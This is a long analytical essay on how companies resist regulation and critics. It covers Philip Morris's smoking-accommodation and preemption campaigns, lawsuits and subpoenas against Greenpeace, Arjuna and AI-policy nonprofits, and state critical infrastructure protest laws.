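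Abroad, Philip Morris mostly paid established associations. In 1994 it gave $200,000 to HORECA, an international association of hotels, restaurants and cafes. It also contributed $20,000 toward a position paper by HOTREC, which lobbied European institutions on behalf of hotels and restaurants. HOTREC welcomed the support but didn't want the Philip Morris name on its materials, and suggested using the name of the company's food business instead.

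The largest of these programs was Courtesy of Choice, which the International Hotel Association ran and Philip Morris planned and funded. The company tested it at the Langham Hilton in London in 1994. One of the program's stated aims was to "guard against intrusive legislation". By late 2001 the association listed the program as operating in more than 50 countries, though this doesn't show how many hotels took part or whether the program stopped any laws. Philip Morris had a more direct effect in Belgium, where it and the national manufacturers' association helped draft a 1993 decree on smoking at work. The decree called for "mutual tolerance" and, if necessary, ventilation to eliminate annoyance.

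Glantz and his colleagues concluded that health campaigners who talk to an organized restaurant association are, with rare exceptions, talking to the tobacco industry. The industry replied in the newspaper Dawn, "We respectfully disagree." The conclusion goes too far, because restaurant owners had their own fears about losing customers, and an association could accept money for a position it already held. The California Restaurant Association even supported a statewide smoking ban in restaurants and bars, largely because it feared that workers would sue over exposure to smoke, a risk that accommodation did not protect owners from.

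### Whether smoking bans hurt business

The prediction of lost business was plausible. Smokers might stay at home or drive to a bar in the next town, and a bar with many smokers had more to lose than a family restaurant. But non-smokers might go out more often, so testing the prediction required sales and employment figures.

Glantz also helped review 97 studies, all produced before September 2002, comparing their findings with their quality and funding. To count as good, a study had to use objective data such as tax receipts, include several years of data from before the law and all the data since, account for trends and random variation, and control for the wider economy. The results differed sharply by funding source.

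| Source of funding | Studies | Concluded that bans hurt business | Peer reviewed | Passed all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry or its allies | 31 | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Other known sources | 60 | 0 | 23 | 21 |
| Unknown | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

According to the review's summary, the industry supported every study that found harm. This slightly overstates the finding, because the funders of six of those 35 studies are unknown. The reviewers also had a point of view, and a health foundation paid for much of the work. But they tried to limit bias by classifying the studies before recording who had funded them, and one of the three assessors knew neither the funding nor the purpose of the review.

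The studies' different methods matter more than their funding. Most of the studies that found harm asked business owners what had happened or what they expected to happen. Owners who had spent months hearing that a smoking ban would ruin them were unreliable sources. A Philip Morris lobbyist reported that the claim of major losses was untrue.

There is strong evidence that smoking bans did not ruin the restaurant trade, but some owners may have lost money. The Institute for Global Tobacco Control (2025) found that 73 percent of studies on tourism reported neutral or positive effects, while some casinos briefly lost revenue. *State of the evidence on economic impacts of smoke-free policies* reviewed 37 such studies and considered only 13 rigorous enough to support conclusions about cause. A citywide average can also hide losses at particular bars.

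### State laws that blocked stronger local ones

Accommodation worked badly for the industry if cities could ban smoking. Tobacco companies had more influence in state capitals than in city councils, so they lobbied for state preemption of local rules. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that many states paired preemption with weak statewide restrictions that had many exemptions. Legislators could then say they had voted for clean air while preventing cities from passing stricter rules.

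Florida passed the first state law preempting local tobacco ordinances in 1985. By the end of 1995, about 1,006 communities had adopted tobacco ordinances, and the industry had promoted preemption in 29 states, according to *Preemption in tobacco control*, a review from the period. At the end of 2001, 18 states preempted local smoking restrictions in workplaces or restaurants.

The industry and its allies argued publicly that businesses in neighboring towns should face the same rules, much as supporters of preempting state AI laws now argue for a single national standard. A bar owner near a city boundary could reasonably worry about competitors on the other side. But a strict state law would also have treated businesses equally, so this concern didn't require a weak one.

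Oklahoma shows how long preemption can last. Its law dates from about 1987, judging by Mowery and colleagues' figures. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025) found no local smoke-free laws there at any time from 1999 to 2021. Tobacco Stops With Me, an Oklahoma health campaign that wants the state to end preemption, cites a 2025 survey in which 74 percent of residents supported making all public spaces smoke-free. The state still preempts local rules. West Virginia also lacks a strong statewide law but lets its cities and counties act, and local laws there protect 65.1 percent of residents, according to the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *What is Preemption?*

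Illinois repealed its preemption of local smoke-free workplace laws in 2005. Only two localities had passed such laws during the part of the study period when preemption was in force, and 27 did so after the repeal. Across all 18 states that had preempted these laws, the 2025 study linked preemption to significantly fewer localities passing them. The link fell just short of statistical significance when measured by the share of localities instead of the number.

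Comparisons between states are hard to interpret because states with little interest in smoking bans may have been more likely to adopt preemption. Mowery and colleagues describe better evidence from Oregon, where a preemptive law let towns keep stricter ordinances they had already passed. Non-smoking restaurant and bar workers in towns without such ordinances had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies than those in towns with them.

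### Project Sunrise

Accommodation was meant to keep smoking acceptable in restaurants. In 1995 Philip Morris began a broader plan, Project Sunrise, to also restore its reputation. A presentation that year, apparently by vice president Ellen Merlo, warned that the declining acceptability of smoking "may prove our biggest challenge". The company planned for several possible futures through 2006, and one part of the plan, Fair Play, dealt with the company's critics.

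According to TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise*, the planners at Philip Morris believed that health campaigners drew strength from money, credibility and unity. They proposed to attack all three and to "drive a wedge between various anti groups". Joshua Slavitt, who worked on policy issues for the company, suggested offering to fund or join groups that wanted to stop shops selling cigarettes to minors. Philip Morris could advertise the partnership if a group accepted, or "question the true agenda of tobacco control advocates" if it refused. The company also hoped that moderate groups would then quarrel with those that wanted smoke-free laws or attacked the industry directly.

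Philip Morris carried out at least some of this. Its consultants researched health organizations extensively from 1997 to 1999. In 1998 it offered to fund an anti-smoking program run by 4-H, an American youth organization. The national office accepted, but many state and local clubs refused after pressure from health groups. The company concluded that it should approach local groups first, because critics would find such deals harder to "detect and sabotage". There is much less evidence that it cut its opponents' funding, although the National Smokers Alliance sued a cancer institute in 1999 over alleged illegal lobbying.

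The share of Americans with a favorable impression of the company rose from 23 percent in 1999 to 39 percent a year later. In January 2004, 58 percent agreed that the tobacco industry was behaving more responsibly than before. Project Sunrise may have helped, but the polls can't show how much, because many other things were happening, including the aftermath of the states' lawsuits.

### The dispute over working with Philip Morris

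Health campaigners disagreed about working with tobacco companies partly because they had different goals. Some accepted that the companies would continue to exist and wanted safer products or fewer smokers, so they saw a use for the companies' scientists and political influence. Others wanted to shrink the industry or replace it with a nonprofit supplier, and they believed a partnership would restore the respectability they had worked to take away.

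The conflict peaked over a 2003 bill to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reportedly negotiated terms with Philip Morris, which then called its support for the bill evidence of a "partnership", to the dismay of the health groups backing the bill. PR Watch's *The Untold Story* argued that the proposed regulations gave the company most of what it wanted, including a requirement that regulators consider the economic effects on tobacco companies. *Making Big Tobacco Give In: You Lose, They Win* (Wander and Malone, 2006) examined an earlier shareholder campaign for health warnings on cigarettes sold worldwide.

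The campaigners who negotiated with Philip Morris had a reasonable case, since a good law binds a company whatever its motives. But the company could advertise itself as newly responsible as soon as the talks became public, while smokers would benefit only if Congress passed the bill, and the 2003 bill failed.

*Public health round-up* reports that in 2019 the World Health Organization's director-general refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International funded, and urged governments to do the same. Refusal avoids lending the company credibility, but it is one of the responses the Sunrise planners had hoped to exploit.

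### How long accommodation delayed smoke-free laws

No single figure for the delay in smoke-free laws applies everywhere. At the end of 2001, twelve years after the Pittsburgh campaign, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law, and even California's law had exemptions. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because campaigners needed to gather evidence and win over the public. *The Control of Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, a policy review, attributes part of the slow progress to fears that such laws would hurt business, which the industry encouraged.

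Preemption laws give the best estimate of the delay. A later study, also called *Preemption in Tobacco Control*, found that states had fully repealed 10 of 25 laws preempting local smoke-free rules, and that repeal took 11 years on average. That figure is probably too long for the cities in those states that would never have acted, and it is too short for cities that were ready to act but where the law remains in force. The voluntary program alone probably caused a much shorter delay, perhaps months in some cities and a few years in others.

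Hospitality businesses could also delay smoking restrictions on their own. *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, a study of New South Wales in Australia, found that pubs and clubs had avoided complete bans because politicians regarded them as important local institutions. Nearly everyone interviewed said the venues' political donations had also helped, though two political advisers firmly denied it.

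Accommodation eventually failed in many places. Its central prediction, that smoking bans would put restaurants out of business, could be checked once a few cities had bans, and their restaurants stayed open. Mowery and colleagues cite several studies in which public support rose after bans took effect, especially among smokers. The debate also shifted from customers' comfort to workers' health, which neither courtesy nor ventilation could protect. The Tobacco Institute may also have been right to worry about making concessions, because once the industry agreed that non-smoking customers deserved separate air, it had trouble explaining why their servers didn't.

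### Telling a sincere compromise from a delaying one

A company's motives are hard to judge when it makes a proposal. Philip Morris's internal plans became public only after litigation, when many legislatures had already voted. The timing of an offer is also weak evidence, because a company that sincerely wants a settlement will also offer one when it fears something worse. A better approach is to ask for terms that the company would accept only if it expected its proposal to work.

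A city could have tested accommodation by measuring the air that waiters breathed. If the readings were still above an agreed limit after two years, a full smoking ban would have taken effect automatically. Agreeing would have carried little risk for a company that trusted its ventilation, but it would have limited how long a company could use accommodation to delay a ban. Legislators could ask for a similar trigger in other industries, including when AI companies offer voluntary commitments in place of rules.

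The limit has to apply to the harm that caused the dispute. Philip Morris could have passed a test of whether diners found the smoke annoying without making restaurant staff any safer. Someone independent also has to measure the harm, since a company that chooses its own auditor can usually find a lenient one.

A demand for preemption is another warning sign, because preemption stops anyone from discovering that a stricter rule works. The sign is not conclusive, since companies can have honest reasons to want uniform rules. Legislators can test those reasons by offering a strict uniform rule. Philip Morris's support for federal regulation is harder to classify than its accommodation campaign, because the 2003 bill would have put the company under a regulator with legal powers. How much the company was conceding depends largely on whether that regulator could have tightened the rules later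 without new legislation.

An honest company might still reject a particular trigger because the limit is too low or the measurements are unreliable. It should then be willing to propose another limit or a better way to measure. If it won't accept any result as proof that its compromise has failed, legislators have good reason to treat the offer as a delaying tactic.

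## Lawsuits and subpoenas against an industry's critics

A lawsuit can drain a critic's money and credibility, two of the strengths that the planners of Philip Morris's Project Sunrise wanted to attack. In February 2026, a North Dakota court ordered Greenpeace to pay $345 million to Energy Transfer, which built the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Greenpeace is appealing and says it can't pay. OpenAI put milder pressure on its critics in 2025. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed records from at least seven nonprofits that it had not sued.

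### What a weak claim can cost

A company can silence a critic with a lawsuit it would probably lose, because each side in American courts normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. For example, a campaign group with a budget of $1 million a year might be 95 percent sure of defeating a claim but have to spend $800,000 to do so. If the company offers to drop the suit in return for the group's silence, the group may be wise to accept.

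Lawsuits also burden critics in ways other than legal fees. During discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents, staff have to search years of email instead of doing their jobs. Donors who expected privacy may stop giving if a company can learn their names, and legislators or former employees may stop writing to a group that might have to hand over their messages. Insurers may raise the price of liability cover or refuse it. A subpoena can cause most of these problems even for a group that nobody has accused of anything.

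A suit by a company that really has been defamed costs the critic as much as a baseless one, so the expense doesn't show that the claim is without merit. It is therefore hard to call a suit a SLAPP, meaning one that mainly burdens a critic, without also judging the claim.

### Anti-SLAPP laws and their gaps

Most American states have a law against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). California's, which dates from 1992, lets a defendant ask the court early in the case to strike out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. A company that sues must then show, with evidence, that it will probably win. Discovery normally stops while the court decides, and a defendant who succeeds recovers its legal fees from the company.

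Some states have no anti-SLAPP law, and Congress has never passed a federal one. Federal courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply to cases before them, and the Fifth Circuit has held that the Texas law doesn't. The laws protect speech and petitioning, so they wouldn't help a protester sued for trespass after chaining himself to a bulldozer. Because they are designed to dismiss claims, they also offer little to a group subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit. The group has to rely on ordinary objections, for example that the request is irrelevant or would expose its supporters.

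Lawsuits can put pressure on large defendants too. In 1994 Philip Morris sued the television network ABC for $10 billion over a report that tobacco companies manipulated nicotine in cigarettes. ABC apologized the next year and paid the company's legal costs. In 1999 the National Smokers Alliance sued a more typical target, a cancer institute.

### Energy Transfer's suit over Standing Rock

The Dakota Access Pipeline crosses the Missouri River upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's reservation, and the tribe says the pipeline threatens its water. According to the Associated Press's *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026), thousands of the tribe's supporters camped in the area for months in 2016 and 2017 to try to block construction, and police made hundreds of arrests. The pipeline opened in 2017.

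Energy Transfer first sued in federal court that year, under a racketeering law written to fight organized crime. The court dismissed the whole suit for failing to state a valid claim, but left the company free to refile its state-law claims. The company refiled them in North Dakota a week later, according to Conflict of Laws' *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* (2026). AFP's *Court orders Greenpeace to pay US$345mil to US oil pipeline company* (2026) notes that North Dakota is one of the states without an anti-SLAPP law.

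Six years of pretrial litigation followed. In March 2025, after a three-week trial in Morton County, a jury awarded the company about $667 million against three Greenpeace organizations. More than $200 million of this was compensatory damages and about $400 million was punitive damages, according to *Judge Slashes Jury Damages in Greenpeace Case to $345 million* (Dubensky, 2025).

The jury's findings differed among the three organizations. It found Greenpeace USA liable on every count, including trespass, nuisance and conspiracy, as Dura (2025) reported in *Judge orders Greenpeace to pay $345 million in pipeline lawsuit*. It found Greenpeace International, which is based in Amsterdam, liable for conspiracy, defamation and interference with the company's business, but rejected the property claims. It found Greenpeace Fund liable on some counts.

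Judge James Gion cut the total damages to $345 million in October 2025. Some of the damages duplicated others, some had no legal basis, and some exceeded the state's caps on punitive damages, according to Gall (2025), in *ND Judge Nearly Halves $660 Million Damages Against Greenpeace in DAPL Lawsuit*. Gion upheld other findings because a jury could reasonably have reached them on the evidence. Energy Transfer objected to the cut, and Gion entered the final judgment on February 27, 2026.

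Greenpeace then asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury instructions were faulty and that the jury pool was biased, since many residents had bad memories of the protests and the local economy depends on energy. Area residents had also received mailers criticizing the protests before the trial. Gion denied the request on November 2, 2026, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). He noted that every juror had sworn to be impartial, and he worried that a second trial in Fargo could delay other cases there for years. But an oath gives little assurance against bias that jurors may not recognize in themselves, and delays to other cases have no bearing on whether the first trial was fair. Gion left Greenpeace's claims of legal error to the appeal, which will go to the North Dakota Supreme Court.

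Isaac writes in *Greenpeace spins courtroom loss into fake victory* that Greenpeace may have to post a bond of up to $25 million while it appeals. The bond alone would be a serious burden for most campaign groups.

### Unlawful conduct or speech

Energy Transfer denies that its suit is a SLAPP. Its lawyer, Trey Cox, told the jury that Greenpeace had exploited a small and disorganized local dispute to promote its own agenda. He accused the group of paying professional protesters, training others, sharing intelligence about the pipeline's route and sending lockboxes, which protesters use to attach themselves to equipment. The company also said Greenpeace had damaged the company's reputation by publishing false statements. Greenpeace replied that there was no evidence for these claims and that it had little or no involvement in the protests.

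If Cox's account is right, much of what Greenpeace did went well beyond expressing an opinion about pipelines. Jason Isaac, who promoted the Texas law against energy boycotts, argues that a case that won such a large verdict can't be meritless. Energy Transfer's claims did persuade a jury, but that jury came from a county that lived through the protests, and its verdict doesn't settle whether the law allows those claims. The judge has already thrown out almost half of the award.

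The company's case is strongest against Greenpeace USA because of the trespass finding. But under *Claiborne Hardware*, the Mississippi boycott case, the company can recover only the losses that unlawful acts caused, so the appeal may depend partly on how much of the $345 million covers such losses.

The case against Greenpeace International is more worrying for other campaigners. The jury rejected the property claims against it but awarded more than $130 million, so its liability rests on what it said and on an alleged agreement with others. Defamation isn't protected speech either. But far more campaigners publish accusations than physically obstruct construction, and a group that would never supply equipment for a blockade could still fear a similar judgment.

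An anti-SLAPP law might have helped Greenpeace only partly. It would have made Energy Transfer produce evidence for its defamation claims in 2019 instead of 2025, which could have saved Greenpeace years of legal costs if the evidence was weak. The trespass claim against Greenpeace USA would probably have gone to trial anyway.

### Greenpeace International's countersuit

Greenpeace International sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam, seeking damages for what it calls abusive litigation. It gave notice of its claim in July 2024 and filed on February 11, 2025, two weeks before the American trial began, according to the North Dakota Supreme Court's opinion in *Energy Transfer, et al. v. Gion, et al* (Tufte, 2026). These dates don't fit the account in Associated Press' *Dutch court agrees to hear Greenpeace lawsuit against US energy company* (2026), which describes the suit as a response to the verdict.

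Greenpeace was the first party to invoke a new European Union directive against SLAPPs, according to The National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026). The directive is meant to let a target based in the EU claim damages at home for an abusive suit filed elsewhere. Without it, a European group sued this way in a state like North Dakota has much less protection.

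Energy Transfer tried to stop the Dutch case in both the United States and Europe. In North Dakota, it asked Judge Gion to bar Greenpeace International from continuing the suit. He refused in September 2025, partly because he thought the Dutch and North Dakota cases raised different issues. The state's Supreme Court overruled him 4 to 1 on May 7, 2026. The majority considered the Dutch suit an attack on the jury's verdict, regardless of how Greenpeace described it. The chief justice dissented because she thought Gion had acted within his discretion.

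The Amsterdam court reached the opposite answer to the same question a few weeks later. Mondaq's *Amsterdam District Court Renders Interim Judgment In International Anti-SLAPP Dispute* reports that the judges refused to wait for the American appeal because the American case concerns Greenpeace's alleged misconduct and the Dutch case concerns Energy Transfer's. They also ruled that the directive doesn't apply, since Energy Transfer sued in 2017 and 2019 and the directive only took effect in May 2024. But they accepted the case under ordinary rules on wrongful acts, because Greenpeace International had run its defense from Amsterdam and claimed to have suffered the harm there.

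Greenpeace called this a victory, and Isaac called it a "forced migration to harder ground". Both descriptions are fair, because the suit survived but could not rely on the law most favorable to it. The court ordered Energy Transfer to pay €1,495 in costs, according to iEnergeia.gr's *Πρώτη νίκη*, which relays Greenpeace's account.

Gion issued the injunction on August 3. North Dakota District Court's *Order and Anti-Suit Injunction* (2026) bars Greenpeace International from pursuing any Dutch claim that requires a finding that the North Dakota case lacked legal foundation. It also bars damages that would offset the verdict and gives the group 14 days to withdraw the forbidden claims. Greenpeace International can still sue over the failed federal racketeering case and over statements Energy Transfer made outside court. It can also argue that the company litigated abusively in North Dakota,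 as long as the argument doesn't depend on the claims there being unfounded.

That last permission may not help Greenpeace much, because although a Dutch court could find that a company pursued a sound claim in an oppressive way, that is much harder to win than a finding that the suit was baseless. American courts usually either block a foreign case or leave it alone, so Transnational Litigation Blog's *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* calls it unusual that this order instead limits what Greenpeace may argue.

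A company that sues a European critic today can't argue that it filed before the directive took effect in May 2024, and it risks a countersuit in the critic's own courts.

### Exxon and Congress turn to investors

ExxonMobil got much more from a smaller lawsuit. In January 2024 it sued Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, and Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group, in federal court in Texas. They had submitted a proposal for its annual meeting that asked the company to cut emissions faster. Companies that want to leave a proposal off the ballot normally seek agreement from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator. Exxon skipped that step and argued in court that the proposal interfered with its ordinary business and repeated ideas that shareholders had already rejected.

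The investors withdrew the proposal within weeks, but Exxon continued its lawsuit. The judge dismissed the claims against Follow This because the Texas court had no jurisdiction over it. He dismissed the rest of the case in June 2024, after Arjuna promised not to submit such proposals to Exxon again.

Exxon had a reasonable argument for excluding the proposal, since a similar one had won only about a tenth of shareholders' votes the year before. It could probably have kept the proposal off the ballot without a lawsuit. By suing, it also got a promise about future years without having to win a ruling that the proposal was improper. Texas's anti-SLAPP law did not protect Arjuna because the case was in federal court.

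Congress can demand records from an industry's critics without filing a lawsuit. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Ceres and As You Sow, two groups that press companies on climate change through their investors. The committee was investigating whether investors' joint climate commitments broke antitrust law, much as the states allege in their suit against the large asset managers. A committee can issue such a subpoena without a judge's approval and can publish what it finds. It can't award damages, so the main threats to the groups were the work of complying, the exposure of private messages, and the chance that later plaintiffs might use those messages.

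### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued the company and challenged its plan to restructure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and several groups unconnected to Musk also objected to the plan because they feared the public would lose charitable assets. Some of these groups were campaigning for AI regulation at the same time.

Encode, which has three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had worked on SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. (The bill is unrelated to the Texas law with a similar name.) One evening in 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI.

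thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a blog post very hostile to the company, reproduces the subpoena's nine requests. Most concern Musk: whether he helped to found Encode, gave it money or coordinated its advocacy. Some of these also name Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Three requests go further:

- the identity of every Encode donor, with the amounts and dates of their gifts
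- all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. He called subpoenas routine and said that lawyers ask for "all" documents as standard language, then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53, and that the process server's visit should not have been a surprise because the server had called ahead.

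Kwon is right that lawyers ask for more than they expect to get, and a company sued by a rich competitor may fairly ask whether he is paying for the briefs against it. But neither point explains the request about SB 53. An earlier request already covered Musk's involvement in Encode's lobbying and policy positions on OpenAI, and would have turned up most of what the company could need about Musk and the bill. The separate request covered Calvin's private messages with legislators about a bill they were still considering.

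Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. Calvin objected to handing over his private communications, and he says OpenAI never responded.

OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, who said neither he nor the group was involved in Musk's suit. OpenAI asked for all of the group's funding sources and its documents on OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Kwon replied that Midas had campaigned in support of Musk's position. That is a weak reason to suspect that Musk funded the group, because people can oppose the same plan without sharing a funder.

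Johnston also reported that the dispute left Midas unable to get insurance. This is one recipient's account, but it is plausible, since an insurer may hesitate to cover a tiny group in a legal dispute with one of the world's most valuable companies.

OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a Bay Area grantmaking charity that belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought the groups' internal communications about organizing and funding, and looked for ties to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on a commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work, called the subpoenas "distressing".

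No judge appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI was entitled to the nonprofits' records. Calvin said a magistrate judge had criticized OpenAI's conduct in discovery, but he was referring to the Musk case more broadly. By October 2025 Kwon considered the matter over. He wrote that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and that discovery had closed. Encode apparently did not hand over its messages, and OpenAI published no evidence that Musk had funded Encode.

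### How the cases compare

| Case | Who started the litigation | Legal basis | Main burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris and ABC | The company | Libel | A $10 billion claim | Apology, legal costs paid |
| Energy Transfer and Greenpeace | The company | Trespass, defamation, conspiracy and other claims | Years of litigation, $345 million judgment | Company won at trial; appeal to come |
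| Exxon and Arjuna | The company | Rules on shareholder proposals | Legal costs | Proposal withdrawn, promise not to repeat it |
| House committee and climate groups | No lawsuit | Congress's power to investigate | Producing documents, publicity | No damages possible |
| OpenAI and nonprofits | Musk, against OpenAI | Discovery from outsiders | Demands for donors and messages, lost insurance | Encode withheld its messages |

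Of the companies, OpenAI was in the most defensive position, and it asked the nonprofits for no money. Its subpoenas are therefore closer to the committee's demands than to Energy Transfer's suit, although critics describe both the subpoenas and the suit as intimidation. With both the subpoenas and the demands, a powerful body used an inquiry into one subject to ask critics for records of their advocacy on another, or at least for more of those records than the inquiry seemed to need.

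The size of the burden also has little to do with how much a company gained. Exxon asked for no damages but obtained a lasting promise. Energy Transfer has won a judgment far larger than Greenpeace USA's reported cash and assets, so it may collect only a fraction of it, and Greenpeace is still campaigning against the company.

### Who fell silent

Arjuna is the clearest example of silence, because it gave up a specific kind of advocacy to end a lawsuit. ABC's apology is nearly as clear. A few months after the apology, lawyers at CBS stopped *60 Minutes* from broadcasting an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, for fear that his old employer would sue. The network showed the interview early in 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published Wigand's testimony. Nobody had sued CBS, so the ABC case isn't the only possible reason for its caution, but CBS had just seen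 a competitor pay up and had good cause to be careful.

OpenAI's critics mostly kept speaking out. Calvin waited to tell the full story until the governor had signed SB 53, though he said this was to avoid distracting from the bill. Eyes on OpenAI planned more advocacy in January 2026. One of its members, the community organizing network PICO California, still intended to stay in the coalition after accepting $450,000 from OpenAI's foundation.

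These groups are a biased sample, because people frightened into silence don't post about it. Johnston thought the subpoena might have worked on him if he had been "just a bit more green". A better study would count public statements by groups that received subpoenas and by similar groups that didn't, before and after 2025. It would also ask lawyers and insurers how many groups dropped a project after hearing about the cases. Until someone does this, claims that such tactics silence critics in general, or that they always backfire, are mostly guesses.

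The evidence is better that the companies attracted criticism they could have avoided. CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, opposed all of Exxon's directors in 2024 over the Arjuna suit, although shareholders reelected them all. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly about the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. He thought Musk was trying to harm the company, which makes his objection more telling than one from Encode's allies. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who often disagrees with AI safety advocates, also thought the published requests contradicted Kwon's explanation.

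It is harder to show that this criticism harmed OpenAI. Calvin waited until after SB 53 was signed to publish his account, so the resulting outcry can't have helped the bill pass. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring that October, with conditions on oversight.

Greenpeace has built a campaign around Energy Transfer's lawsuit against it, including a short film with the actor Javier Bardem. Bigda's *Energy Transfer's SLAPP*, published by Greenpeace International, claims that the suit has failed and has strengthened collective resistance. Environmental groups did rally to Greenpeace after the verdict, but Michael Gerrard, who directs Columbia Law School's climate change law center, told AFP that the judgment was "devastating" for both Greenpeace and the wider movement. The groups' support does not remove the $345 million judgment, and smaller groups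 that watched the trial may have paid more attention to that amount than to the support.

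## Critical infrastructure protest laws and data centers

Energy Transfer won its judgment against Greenpeace using only ordinary civil claims, such as trespass and defamation. Since 2017, state legislators have added criminal penalties through critical infrastructure protest laws, written mainly with pipelines in mind. Louisiana's law probably covers some data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and other states' laws protect the power and fiber-optic equipment that data centers depend on. But opponents of data centers mostly work through zoning hearings and elections, which these laws don't restrict.

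### Oklahoma's law, and how Louisiana and Texas differ

A typical law lists the protected facilities, sets higher penalties for trespass or damage there than elsewhere, and makes organizations liable if they support an offender. Oklahoma's law, which took effect in May 2017, does all three. The list in Oklahoma Statutes' *Critical infrastructure facility* (2025) includes refineries, power plants, substations, water treatment plants, cell towers, fiber-optic lines and railroad tracks. Most of these are covered only if they are fenced or have clear signs that forbid entry.

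Suppose five people climb the fence of an oil pumping station and chain themselves to equipment to stop work. Entering without permission is a misdemeanor, but their intent to "impede or inhibit operations" makes it a felony. Each faces a fine of at least $10,000, a prison term, or both. If one of them paints a slogan on a pump, she has defaced equipment, which the law covers in the same clause as destroying it. She could be fined $100,000 and sent to prison for up to ten years.

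An organization that conspired with the protesters would pay ten times the individual fine, or at least $100,000 for the blockade and $1 million for the slogan. Conspiracy normally requires an agreement to commit the crime, so a group that helped plan the blockade would be at risk, while one that only shared the protesters' views should be safe.

| Conduct | Oklahoma | Louisiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
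| Entering without permission | Misdemeanor: at least $1,000, six months in jail, or both | Up to five years in prison, $1,000, or both | Covered only with intent to disrupt or damage |
| Entering with intent to disrupt | Felony: at least $10,000, prison, or both | Same as entering | Up to a year in jail and $4,000; up to two years and $10,000 if the disruption happens |
| Damage | $100,000, up to ten years, or both | A separate crime | Third-degree felony, unless the damage is superficial |
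| Organizations | Ten times the individual fine | No special fine for entry | $500,000 |

Texas would treat the painted slogan much more leniently, because *Tex. Gov't Code Section 424.051* (2019) makes it a defense that the damage was only superficial. Texas law is harder on organizations in another way, because it lets a site's owner sue anyone whose conduct amounts to one of the offenses, along with any organization that knowingly paid for it.

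Louisiana has the most severe penalties for simple entry, and legislators have kept adding to them. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 507* (2024) allows up to ten years in prison for a second offense. It also sets a sentence of three to 15 years for entry during a state of emergency, which the head of a single parish (the state's equivalent of a county) can declare. Governor John Bel Edwards vetoed a bill in 2020 that had the same sentences for entry during an emergency.

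The Louisiana law exempts "lawful assembly" and peaceful demonstrations. This protects people who stand on a public road with signs, but it gives much less protection to anyone who crosses a boundary, because the assembly must be lawful. The law gives hobbyists broader protection by exempting fishing, hunting and birdwatching in the open areas around a pipeline.

### From Standing Rock to at least 21 states

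According to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which campaigns for the right to protest and tracks bills that restrict it, the sponsor of Oklahoma's law told a House committee that the Dakota Access Pipeline protests at Standing Rock had prompted the bill. Public Radio Tulsa's *"Critical Infrastructure" Bill Seen as Deterrent for Protests Sent to Oklahoma Senate* (2017) reported that the House passed it easily, over complaints that it was meant to discourage similar protests.

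ALEC began circulating its model bill on critical infrastructure in late 2017. ICNL told Congress that the bill came with a letter from a group of fossil fuel companies asking legislators to support it. That letter is stronger evidence of what the industry wanted than most of the records behind the anti-boycott laws. Johnson (2019), writing for a legislative tracking service, counted nine states that had enacted some form of the model by October 2019.

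In October 2025, ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker* listed enacted infrastructure laws in 21 states. Two of those states, Oregon and Utah, had narrowed their bills considerably before passing them. The total may have risen since, because ICNL recorded six more protest laws of all kinds over the following year. Other counts range from 17 states, in a Climate Cabinet report cited by Mother Jones, to 22, in a news article reposted by Portside. The counts probably differ because their compilers disagree on how closely a law must resemble the model.

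These laws drew bipartisan support more often than anti-ESG laws did. Democratic governors signed versions in Louisiana, Kentucky, Kansas and North Carolina, while Wyoming's Republican governor, Matt Mead, vetoed one in 2018. That year, Minnesota's Democratic governor vetoed a bill that would have extended liability to people who recruited or advised trespassers.

### Arrests, lawsuits and deterrence

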